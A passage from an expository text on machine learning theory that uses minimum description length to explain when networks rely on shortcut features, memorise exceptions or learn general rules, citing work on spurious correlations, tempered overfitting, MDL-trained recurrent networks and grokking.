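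LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, raise a difficulty for measuring the description length of features one at a time. Each of their inputs is a long list of plus and minus ones. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, but the third entry alone nearly always matches it. They proved that if exceptions to this match are rare enough, a two-layer network gets almost all the ordinary cases right and almost all the exceptions wrong, even after enough examples to learn the real rule had there been no shortcut. Once the network is confident about most cases, those cases hardly change its weights, and the part that computes the rule almost stops growing.

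Description length predicts a delay here too. Suppose a network needs 1,000 cases to learn a rule by itself, at about 1 bit each. Describing the rule then takes roughly 1,000 bits. The rule saves only 0.08 bits per case compared with a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, so it needs more than 12,000 cases to give the shorter total description. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with more frequent exceptions, the networks did eventually learn the rule. Their formula for a simplified network implies that the rule takes about three times as long to overtake the shortcut when exceptions fall from 5% to 1% of cases, compared with a factor of 3.5 in the bird example. The agreement is encouraging, but their proof doesn't cover frequent exceptions, and it gives no switching point to compare with a measured description length for the rule.

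### When extra data fails for other reasons

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested networks on parity rules, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. With 18 input bits, specifying which nine matter takes less than 16 bits. For a compressor that already had a list of such rules, the right rule would be a shorter description than a lookup table after 16 cases. A transformer trained on 8,000 cases labelled only 76% of new cases correctly. What matters for a network is evidently how hard the rule is for it to learn, and counting bits in a convenient notation can underestimate this by a factor of hundreds.

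Paren trained transformers and plain feed-forward networks on two such features of different size and reliability. Both kinds of network used the best available feature in every case once there were 80,000 examples. This fits the lower data limit, though Paren didn't measure description lengths or predict where the switches would come. A harder test included one perfect feature and five simple ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted almost all the training data but usually failed to use the perfect feature when it spanned ten or more bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the feed-forward networks improved, but the transformers often got worse.

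Slow training explains some of these losses. With the number of training steps fixed at 10,000, raising the number of examples from 8,000 to 80,000 cut the transformer's accuracy on the 18-bit task from 76% to 50%, no better than guessing. The transformer did hardly better on its training data, so it had not switched to a more complex predictor. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer trained on 80,000 examples got everything right. Anyone who sees performance fall as data are added should therefore check training accuracy before concluding that the network has passed an upper data limit.

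Extra data can also introduce a new correlation. *When More is Less* (2023) covers four collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on two hospitals did worse on its worst group of patients than a model trained on one, even though the test included both hospitals. When all the scans come from one hospital, identifying the hospital saves no bits. If a second hospital contributes as many scans, and a disease appears in 10% of the scans from one and 40% from the other, knowing the hospital saves 0.09 bits per scan. A hospital detector that takes 500 bits to describe would save more than that after about 5,500 scans.

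Removing data can also help, but this is harder to explain. Sagawa and colleagues discarded part of the majority group and got low error on the minority, in models large enough to fit every training image. Keeping all the data and giving the minority more weight did not work. In the bird example, with a perfect shape rule, discarding ordinary birds shortens the lookup table and the background rule's exception list. The shape rule stays at 300 bits, so discarding birds can never make it the shortest description. It can have the opposite effect. If a learner would choose the shape rule for 2,000 birds, 100 of them exceptions, then keeping only 100 of the ordinary birds cuts the lookup table to 200 bits, and the learner chooses the table instead. A network that blends features may still gain, because the background no longer helps it predict the labels, but the break-even formula doesn't account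 for that gain.

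## What memorised exceptions do to predictions on new inputs

Whether an exception list changes the answers on new cases depends on how the predictor stores it.

Memorising individual exceptions does little harm to predictions on new inputs. Suppose a rule identifies birds correctly by shape, but 10% of the labels on 10,000 training photographs are wrong at random. A predictor could fit every label by following the rule except on the 1,000 or so mislabelled photographs, which it recognises individually. A new photograph will almost never match one of these, so the predictor does about as well on new birds as the rule alone.

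Naming inputs takes many bits, as Manoj and Srebro (2023) point out in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*. The exception lists in the bird example were short because Alice and Bob had the photographs in the same order, so each list could be written as a string of 0s and 1s. A predictor that receives one photograph at a time has no order to rely on and must recognise each exception by its content. If the image files were random strings, telling 10,000 of them apart would take about the first 27 bits of each. Naming 1,000 exceptions would then take about 27,000 bits, compared with 4,690 for the string.

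### Corrections that spread to new inputs

Manoj and Srebro study an MDL learner that must fit every training label with a single program. They show that the learner can do this without listing individual inputs by using a pseudo-random function, a fixed program whose outputs look like coin tosses.

If one of ten photographs has a wrong label, a function that reverses the shape rule's answer on a random tenth of all possible photographs might match all ten labels. The chance that it reverses the answer for only the mislabelled one of the ten is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 26. In a numbered series of such functions, one of the first few dozen will probably work, and its number takes about 5 bits to state. For m inputs with a share L of exceptions, the chance is 2^(−mH(L)), so stating the number takes about mH(L) bits. That is as short as the string of 0s and 1s, and the function works on photographs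 in any order.

The series also needs a short description. Manoj and Srebro know of no explicit formula for a suitable series, but they prove by a counting argument that one exists. Their program searches all the candidates in a fixed order and uses the first that works. The program is short, but it would take an extremely long time to run.

On new photographs, the function still reverses a share L of the shape rule's answers, but these reversals are unrelated to the noise in the new labels. The final answer disagrees with the label if the rule disagreed with the label and the function kept its answer, or if the rule agreed with the label and the function reversed its answer. Each case has probability L(1 − L), so the error rate is 2L(1 − L), or 18% with 10% noise. The shape rule alone would have a 10% error rate because the new labels are noisy too. Measured against the birds' true species,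 the shape rule would make no errors and the MDL predictor would be wrong 10% of the time.

A function that reversed fewer answers would do less harm but take more bits to specify. One that reverses the answers for 1% of all photographs would bring the error down to 10.8%. Specifying one that also makes all 1,000 corrections would take about 6,770 bits instead of 4,690, so an MDL learner would reject it.

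This construction is only one short program that fits the data, and the shortest might work differently. Manoj and Srebro prove that with random label noise, the shortest program's error still tends to 2L(1 − L). Any program that fits the labels needs about mH(L) bits to reproduce the noise. A program hardly longer than that has no bits left to encode which inputs were in the training set. It departs from the true rule on a share L of the training inputs, and if it departed at a different rate on other inputs, its answers would help to reveal which inputs it had trained on. It must therefore depart from the rule at about the same rate on new inputs too.

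### How bad the error can get

Labelling errors may not be random, and even the best short rule may make errors that depend on the input. In this general case, Manoj and Srebro prove that the limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L)), where L is the error rate of any rule with a fixed description length. Their proof combines the description length of about mH(L) bits with a sharper form of the bound for predictors that fit all their training data.

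| Error of the rule alone | With random label noise | General upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

Manoj and Srebro call this overfitting tempered, using a term from Mallinar and colleagues' 2022 classification. Overfitting is benign if the error still approaches the lowest possible rate, and catastrophic if the predictor becomes no better than guessing. Here the error is higher than the rule's but stays below 50% whenever the rule's does. Copying the label of the most similar training case gives the same error, 2L(1 − L), under random noise.

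The damage can also be smaller. Suppose a fifth of the photographs are recognisably blurred, people label those by tossing a coin, and all other labels are right. The best possible error is again 10%. An MDL learner can confine its corrections to the blurred photographs, where its answers were guesses anyway, so its error stays at 10%. Manoj and Srebro left open whether the shortest program's error can exceed 2L(1 − L).

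A learner could instead keep the exceptions out of the predictor. In a two-part code, Bob needs the exception list only to recover the training labels, and he can use the rule alone on new birds. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found that even then the limiting error is still 1 − 2^(−H(L)) in the worst case over all distributions and description languages.

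Their example has one good predictor, with an error rate of, say, 10%, and an unlimited number of bad ones, each wrong 27% of the time. With enough bad predictors, one will fit all the training labels by chance. Identifying it takes about −log₂ 0.73 = 0.454 bits per training case. Listing the good predictor's exceptions takes 0.469 bits per case, so the shortest two-part code uses the bad predictor.

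The remedy is to multiply the predictor's length by a factor that grows with the number of cases m, such as √m (100 for 10,000 cases), before adding the length of the exception list. The learner then allows more training errors, and its error rate tends to at most that of the best short predictor. A learner that must fit every label can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% if the description language is badly chosen. The tempered result for programs depends on a language in which pseudo-random functions have short descriptions.

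### A rule and its noise in one network

Manoj and Srebro's program is far too slow to resemble a neural network, which computes its answer in a fixed number of layers. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024), Harel, Hoza and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest network that fits a noisy training set. Their networks have weights of 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its input passes a threshold. The correct labels come from another network of the same kind, the teacher, and noise flips a fraction ε of them.

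A network that fits the training labels, including the reversed ones, can be built from two unconnected parts. The rule part copies the teacher. The noise part outputs 1 on the training inputs with reversed labels and 0 on the other training inputs. Two final layers combine the outputs with XOR, which gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, so a 1 from the noise part reverses the rule part's answer. For N training cases, the noise part needs about N × H(ε) weights plus terms that grow more slowly. At one bit per weight, the leading term, in bits, is the same as before.

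The smallest fitting network has no more weights than this construction, so an information argument like Manoj and Srebro's gives the same two limits, 2ε(1 − ε) for random noise and at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)) in general. Harel and colleagues prove the same for a network drawn at random from all those that fit the labels. Their result allows many more weights than training cases, provided there are far fewer units than cases. In their design, one setting can switch off an unneeded unit, whatever its incoming weights, so surplus weights hardly reduce the chance that a random network fits.

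These theorems make it more plausible that fitting noise worsens real networks' predictions to a similar degree, and Mallinar and colleagues had seen tempered overfitting in experiments. But the proofs require at least 16 layers and very wide networks, and ordinary training produces neither the smallest network nor a random one.

### When the exceptions contradict a shortcut

Unlike random labelling errors, the exceptions to a shortcut have a pattern to learn, since every waterbird on land has the shape of a waterbird. If a learner instead keeps the background rule, which is wrong for 5% of the training birds, and stores the exceptions by name, it will be wrong on 5% of new birds from the same conditions. If it reproduces the exceptions with a pseudo-random function, it will be wrong on 9.5%. Once half the birds appear on the other background, both versions are wrong 50% of the time. The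 harm comes from keeping the background rule, and memorising the exceptions hides this by bringing the training error to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues studied this in 2020 by measuring worst-group error, the highest error rate among the groups formed by combining each label with each value of the misleading feature. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they trained an image network at widths from 1 to 96 to recognise blond hair, with gender as the misleading feature. On Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. In both cases they reweighted the training data so that every group counted equally.

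The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%, even though the average test error fell. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 combinations. No model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4%. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every size.

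The researchers used a synthetic task to vary the causes separately. Each of 3,000 cases had 100 numbers that weakly indicated the label and 100 that strongly indicated a misleading attribute, which matched the label in 90% of cases. Large models again did badly on the minority, with an error of about 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model. Model size alone was not the cause, because large models did best when the researchers replaced the misleading numbers with noise, and did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size.

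These results fit Sagawa and colleagues' proposal that large models tend to learn the solution that leaves fewer cases to memorise. A model that relies on the misleading feature has to memorise only the minority, whereas one that relies on the weaker but reliable feature has to memorise every case in which that feature is unclear, and most of those are in the majority. They prove a version of this for a linear model with many extra inputs that are pure noise. The noise is almost unique to each case, so the model can memorise a case by putting weight on its noise. Each memorised case adds to the overall size of the weights, and training favours the solution with the smallest weights. With a large enough majority and enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds, but without the noise inputs, reweighting can keep it below a quarter.

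The theory also explains why discarding majority data helped and reweighting didn't. When a linear model of this kind can fit every case, training leads to the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest cases. Counting a case ten times doesn't change the case's position, so the boundary stays the same, whereas removing majority cases changes what the model has to memorise.

The earlier bird calculation didn't include this effect because its shape rule was perfect. Suppose instead that the shape rule is wrong on a random 10% of birds, and that 2,000 of the 40,000 training birds are on the unusual background. The table shows the result if the learner keeps all 2,000 birds on the unusual background but only 2,000 of the others.

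| | Exceptions to background rule | Exceptions to shape rule | Background rule, total bits | Shape rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 birds | 2,000 | 4,000 | 11,476 | 19,060 |
| Balanced 4,000 birds | 2,000 | 400 | 4,020 | 2,176 |

The shape rule becomes the shorter description and is also shorter than a 4,000-bit lookup table. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced 3.4% of the data and got a worst-group error of 15.1%. The small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and almost the same average error.

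### How memorising removes the reason to learn the better rule

Counting memorised cases compares finished solutions, but Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) look at what happens during training in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. In their example, an easily learned shortcut matches the label in 90% of cases, while a core feature always indicates the label but takes longer to learn. Some versions also give each case its own random details.

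Without random details in the inputs, the model first learns the shortcut and gets the majority right. The remaining errors all come from the minority, and the model can remove them only by shifting its weight to the core feature, so it generalises well. With the details, it can memorise the minority cases instead. Training error again falls to zero, so no errors remain to push the model towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear model as the training set grows and the penalty on large weights shrinks. Training accuracy tends to 100% with or without the details. On new cases, the model trained without them is almost always right, while the model trained with them almost always follows the shortcut, as long as the details are numerous and the shortcut is strong enough.

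The shortcut is equally reliable in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of having an opportunity to memorise. The same problem may arise with real photographs, because nearly all of them contain details that no other photograph shares.

On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a model's confidence in each training image's label depended on having trained on that image. The dependence was greater for birds on the unusual background, as expected if the model had memorised them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models in other image tasks often got every minority training case right but still did poorly on minority cases in validation and test data.

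Bayat and colleagues then tried to restore the lost incentive. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data and recorded each one's predictions for the half it hadn't seen. When they trained the final model, they gave less weight to cases where the held-out prediction was right and more to cases where it was wrong. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, with smaller gains on two text tasks. The model also memorised less by their measure. However, the method gives more weight to minority cases, which could help by itself, so the gains don't show how much of the original failure was due to memorising.

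An experiment on a small regression task with noisy targets suggests that not all memorising is harmful. It varied the strength of the random details. When the details were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the leftover noise, which produced narrow spikes at the training points and did no harm elsewhere. This is the neural counterpart of a list of individual exceptions. When the details were stronger, the model relied on them and learned the curve only partly. When there were none, the model had to bend its curve to reach the noisy points, and its predictions between them became useless.

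### Larger pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models trained on millions or billions of captioned images. These models classify a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions, without any training on the task. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, where the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group a model classifies least well, was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead the model about the type of car.

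Larger models also tend to have different designs and training data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, but lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 16 of them. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, with an average drop of 4.2 percentage points, so size had no consistent effect there. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

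Greater size evidently doesn't stop models from relying on shortcuts. It made the problem worse in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't do so reliably. The two results are compatible because the pretrained models never trained on the test tasks, so they had no exceptions from them to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation applies to large models trained on a particular task until they make no training errors. Sarridis and colleagues tested no model above 3.6 billion parameters, so their results don't cover the largest current models.

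Findings on language models conflict. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites work that links memorising to poorer generalisation in logic, mathematics and coding, and other work in which memorising wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning. With the paper's own method, a model first learns data by rote and can then generalise from them after fine-tuning on what they mean.

### When memorising is necessary

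Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes must memorise to reach the best accuracy. He counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it correctly after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

His argument starts from the observation that a class such as "bird" contains a few common kinds of case, such as a familiar species in plain view, and a great many rare ones, such as an unusual species half hidden by leaves. This makes the distribution long-tailed. In a training set of n cases, some kinds will appear exactly once. Memorising the label of such a case gains almost nothing if its kind will hardly ever appear again, but improves accuracy on future cases if the kind makes up about one case in n. The learner can't tell from a single example how rare its kind is, so it has to memorise both sorts to avoid losing the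 useful ones.

Feldman proved that for each training case that is the only one of its kind and that the learner gets wrong, the expected error rate rises by the average frequency of kinds that appear once in the training data. In his example, there are 50,000 training cases and 50,000 kinds, with the i-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training cases are then the only one of their kind, and each one the learner doesn't fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected error rate, where n is the number of training cases. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best achievable error is about 15%.

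Memorising a mislabelled case can also be worthwhile if it is the only one of its kind and the given label is still more likely to be right than any other. If there are many other examples of the same kind, the correct label can be learned from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Differentially private training provides indirect evidence, because it limits how much any one case can affect the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites networks whose accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 92.8% to 82.7% under such training. Private training can also lower accuracy in other ways, so the rare cases may not account for all of this loss. In a more direct test, Feldman and Zhang found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made the model much less accurate on its partner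 but hardly affected other test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theory's special settings resemble typical data sets.

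Feldman and Bayat et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make opposite assumptions about the exceptions. The learner can't work out the labels of Feldman's rare cases from the rest of the data, so memorising them doesn't displace a better rule. Bayat et al.'s waterbirds on land have the same bills and feet as waterbirds on water, so a model that memorises them misses a rule it could have learned. Training error is zero in both cases, but one can distinguish them by leaving some exceptions out of training and checking whether any available rule predicts them.

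The same distinction limits how much a heavier penalty on description length can help. Zhu and Srebro's penalty protects a learner from complicated predictors that fit by luck, and their guarantee compares the learner with one short rule as the data grow without limit. Feldman's learner has about as many kinds of case to learn as training examples, so no short rule covers them all. A penalty strong enough to stop it from storing wrong labels would also stop it from storing the rare species it has seen only once.

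## Whether trained networks settle on the shortest description

The calculations so far assume a learner that minimises total description length. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, without measuring description length. The switching points in the digit experiment suggest that small image networks behave much like compressors, but Marty and colleagues derived the description lengths in that experiment from the training procedure itself. A stricter test is to fix a code for networks in advance and check whether training finds the network with the shortest total description, or at least stays at that network when started from it.

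### Training networks to minimise bits

Formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a precise rule, suit this test because researchers know the right rule exactly. The network reads each string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. One of the simplest formal languages is the equal-blocks language from earlier, now written as a block of a's followed by an equally long block of b's. Once the first b appears, a network that has counted the a's can predict every remaining symbol, including the end of the string.

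Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next, to minimise the two-part code directly. The first part describes the network by giving the number of units and, for each unit, its outgoing connections, their weights and the function that turns the unit's input into its output. Simpler functions take fewer bits. Passing the input on unchanged takes none, while a step from 0 to 1 takes 8. The second part encodes the training strings with the network's probabilities.

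Each weight is a fraction. The code uses one bit for the sign, then gives the numerator and denominator in binary, each with a prefix that shows its length. The fractions 2/5 and 1/10 each take 13 bits. The number 0.02234 is smaller but takes 57 bits, because it equals 1117/50,000.

Gradient descent can't minimise total description length, because a tiny change in a weight can make its description much longer. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001, for example, lengthens its description from 13 bits to 51. Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which ran for 25,000 generations on a population of 125,000 networks. At each step, it picked two networks at random and replaced the one with the longer total description by a slightly altered copy of the other. The alteration could change a weight, or add or remove a unit or connection.

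For comparison, they trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent and picked the best network of each kind by its test results.

| Task | Training examples | MDL network | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks of two letters | 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Equal blocks of four letters | 100 | 68.6% | 99.8% |
| Equal blocks of four letters | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
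| Matched parentheses | 100 | 69.9% | 10.9% |
| Matched parentheses | 500 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 74.9% |

For the blocks and addition, accuracy is the share of correct predictions where the rule fully determines the next symbol. For parentheses, the rule never fully determines it, so the measure is how often a network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.5%. This test is demanding, so the standard networks' score of 11% doesn't mean they had learned almost nothing.

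The accuracies for equal blocks are close, but the MDL networks are small enough to analyse by hand, and for several tasks the researchers proved that the network is right for strings of any length. The MDL network did much worse than the standard one with only 100 four-letter strings. That fits the lower data limit described earlier, because with so few strings the rule may not save enough bits to justify the counters it needs. The search may also have missed a better network.

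### Comparing objectives at a correct network

When a standard network fails, gradient descent may have missed the right weights, or the wrong weights may score better on the objective. To distinguish these explanations, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a correct network by hand for the equal-blocks language. The network is an LSTM, a common recurrent network whose gates control what enters and leaves its memory. It adds one to a counter for each a and subtracts one for each b, and it is correct for blocks of any length.

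They also trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the penalties on weights and other settings. The best network, trained on blocks of up to 21 letters, reached 77.3% accuracy on blocks of up to 1,500. It was correct on blocks of up to 72 letters but failed at 73, where it began to accept strings with one b too few.

Lan and colleagues then compared how different objectives score the two networks. Both predicted the training strings about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty for complexity. The standard penalties are L1, which adds up the sizes of the weights, and L2, which adds up their squares. At the weakest L2 setting they tried, the best score (lower is better) was about 37,200 near the hand-built network and 42 near the trained one, so this objective strongly favours the trained network, which miscounts. The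 MDL objective reversed the order, with 3,920 near the hand-built network and 5,880 near the trained one.

An LSTM's counter stays exact only if the gates are almost fully open or shut. This requires large weights, and the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and 254. The L2 penalty for a weight of 127 is 127², or 16,129. In the bit code, the same weight takes 19 bits, only 6 more than a weight of 1/10.

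A small weight can hold a great deal of information. One can store a string of binary digits w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on in a single number by adding up (2wᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ. The string 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. The number stays below 1 however long the string is, and one can recover every digit from it. A single weight could therefore contain the whole training set while adding almost nothing to an L1 or L2 penalty. Lan and colleagues think gradient descent would probably never find such a weight, but it can tune weights precisely to accidents of the training sample, which is a milder form of the same problem.

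The researchers' comparison covered only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weights around each network, so a network that scores better on any of the objectives could lie outside that slice. The MDL score may also penalise the trained network too heavily. Gradient descent produces weights with many digits, and the researchers rounded them only to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. Coarser rounding might have shortened the description without changing the predictions.

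### Continuing to train a correct network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested where training goes when it starts from a correct network. They used six formal languages, including nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they put a network that already gave the right probabilities into the starting population of a genetic search, then ran the search under one of four objectives. They tested the final networks on every string up to a set length. The table shows how many more bits it takes to encode the test strings with each final network's probabilities than with the true ones.

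| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks of two letters | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal blocks of three letters | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

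(A negative figure is possible because the test set leaves out long strings, so a network can gain by giving short ones too much probability.)

The networks without a penalty overfitted even though the researchers capped their size at three times that of the correct network. On the English fragment, the final network encoded the training strings in 4.0% fewer bits than the true probabilities would need, but took 39.4% more on the test strings. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, the other objectives did better on the simplest languages but still drifted from the optimum on the harder ones. The MDL networks stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on all six languages.

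MDL didn't keep every correct network, however. For parentheses and brackets, the search started from a correct network of 579 bits and ended with one of 327 bits that makes small errors. When only the weights could change, it found a network of 490 bits that matches the true probabilities almost exactly. Adding the bits for the 500 training strings brings the totals to about 2,457 for the flawed network and 2,612 for the accurate one, so an MDL learner should choose the flawed network. It needs about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, but its description is 163 bits shorter. At that rate, the accurate network would give the shorter total after roughly 9,300 strings.

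In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues continued training correct networks by gradient descent on three of the languages. They couldn't include MDL, for the reason given above. Every objective moved the network away from the optimum, but without a penalty the drift was tiny, with the excess on the test strings rising from 0.1% to 0.2% for two-letter blocks and from 0.8% to 1.0% for parentheses. With L1 or L2, the excess reached as much as 5.0%. In five of the six cases with a penalty, the training strings also took more bits than before, so the penalty worsened the fit to the data rather than letting the network overfit. These results support the claim that L1 and L2 are the wrong objectives for such tasks, but they are weaker evidence that gradient descent without a penalty ruins a correct solution.

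For two-letter blocks without a penalty, gradient descent lengthened the description of the weights from 274 bits to 5,524 but hardly changed the predictions. Most of the new digits therefore make no difference to the predictions, and a code that counts them all will overstate how complex the network is.

The genetic search also takes a lot of computation. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, or about 12,000 core-hours, to improve networks that take less than 1,000 bits to describe. The gradient-descent runs took under an hour on a personal computer. Networks in practical use have millions or billions of weights. To reach that scale, Abudy and colleagues suggest either faster hardware and software for this kind of search or a smooth approximation to description length that gradient descent could minimise. They expect MDL to help transformers too, but nobody had tested it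 on them.

### Measuring complexity during grokking

Researchers can use grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising, to study compression in networks trained by gradient descent. If a network replaces a lookup table with a rule, its description length should rise and then fall.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, Branton DeMoss and colleagues at Oxford measured this by compressing the network's weights with an ordinary file-compression program. They first removed unimportant detail by rounding the weights and replacing each weight matrix with a simpler approximation, as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance. The compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made from the raw weights. The raw-weight files hardly changed in size during training.

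In one experiment, small transformers were trained to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. Each operation has 12,769 possible equations, and training used 20% or 30% of them. With regularisation, a network's complexity rose while it memorised the training equations, then peaked and fell as it began to answer new equations correctly. Without regularisation, complexity rose and stayed high, and the network never generalised.

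DeMoss and colleagues also designed a regulariser meant to shorten descriptions. It combines weight decay, a penalty on complicated matrices, and random noise in the weights, which stops the network from storing information in their least significant digits. Networks trained with it had a shorter total description than those trained with weight decay alone. But the latter also generalised, so a network can learn the rule without reaching the shortest description that training could find.

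The trend in measured complexity is more reliable than the absolute numbers. With 2,554 training equations, the earlier square-root bound guarantees anything only for descriptions shorter than about 7,400 bits, and none of the networks compressed well enough to get a useful guarantee. A plain list of the answers would take about 17,400 bits. File compression gives only an upper limit on complexity, so the networks may be simpler than they appear. Complexity also falls as the networks generalise, but this alone doesn't show that a preference for simplicity caused the generalisation.

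### Why weight decay can favour a rule

Varma and colleagues attribute the shift from memorising to a general rule to two opposing pressures during training. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger outputs and usually larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A mechanism that produces large outputs from small weights therefore strengthens at the expense of one that needs large weights. Only the lookup table needs more weight for each new case, so the rule eventually replaces it as long as there are enough possible cases to train on. The experiments described earlier tested this explanation and found a critical amount of data below which a network that has learned modular addition goes back to memorising.

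The rule's greater efficiency explains why the network eventually settles on it over the lookup table, but not why this happens late in training. Varma and colleagues built a simplified model with two fixed sets of answers, one from the rule and one from the table, and let training adjust only how strongly each contributed. Generalisation came late only when the rule was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the rule and the table were learned equally fast, the model generalised from the start, and when the rule was less efficient, the model never generalised.

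Weight decay favours the rule over the lookup table in modular addition, but penalties on large weights worked against the rule in the formal-language experiments. This is because the modular-addition rule gives confident answers with smaller weights than the table does, while exact counting in an LSTM needs large weights to keep the gates almost fully open or shut. Weight size is therefore an unreliable proxy for description length, and a network trained with weight decay will favour a short rule only if its architecture can express that rule with small weights.

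The critical amount of data also shows that weight size can differ greatly from the length of an ordinary program. At that amount, somewhat below 1,500 sums, the rule and a table of the answers have equal weight size. If that meant equal length in bits, the rule would be about 10,000 bits long, but a short computer program can add two numbers modulo 113 in far fewer bits.

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay, since other researchers have seen grokking without it, though more slowly. The team suspects that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, but didn't test this. They also note that modular arithmetic is unusual because its solutions are a lookup table and a general rule, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, each with many partial solutions, so it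 may improve without a sudden switch.

*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) found that several measures of complexity fell together when transformers generalised. The paper explains this with a simplified model that trades fit against complexity, but presents the explanation as a hypothesis for transformers, not a proof about gradient descent.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long plain feed-forward networks take to generalise on modular arithmetic. The time scaled as the amount of data to the power −2.04, so 41% more data halved it. Doubling the network's width shortened the time by a factor of only 1.2, though this estimate rests on three widths. More data lengthens a lookup table of the examples but not the rule, so we would expect data to have a strong effect if networks favour shorter descriptions.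 However, the same effect would follow if more data ruled out more wrong answers, and the paper leaves open whether a minimum description length argument can predict where the transition occurs.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, unlike networks trained only on modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) answer prompts like "226 − 68 =". The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, encodes every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

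To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on prompts it normally got right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

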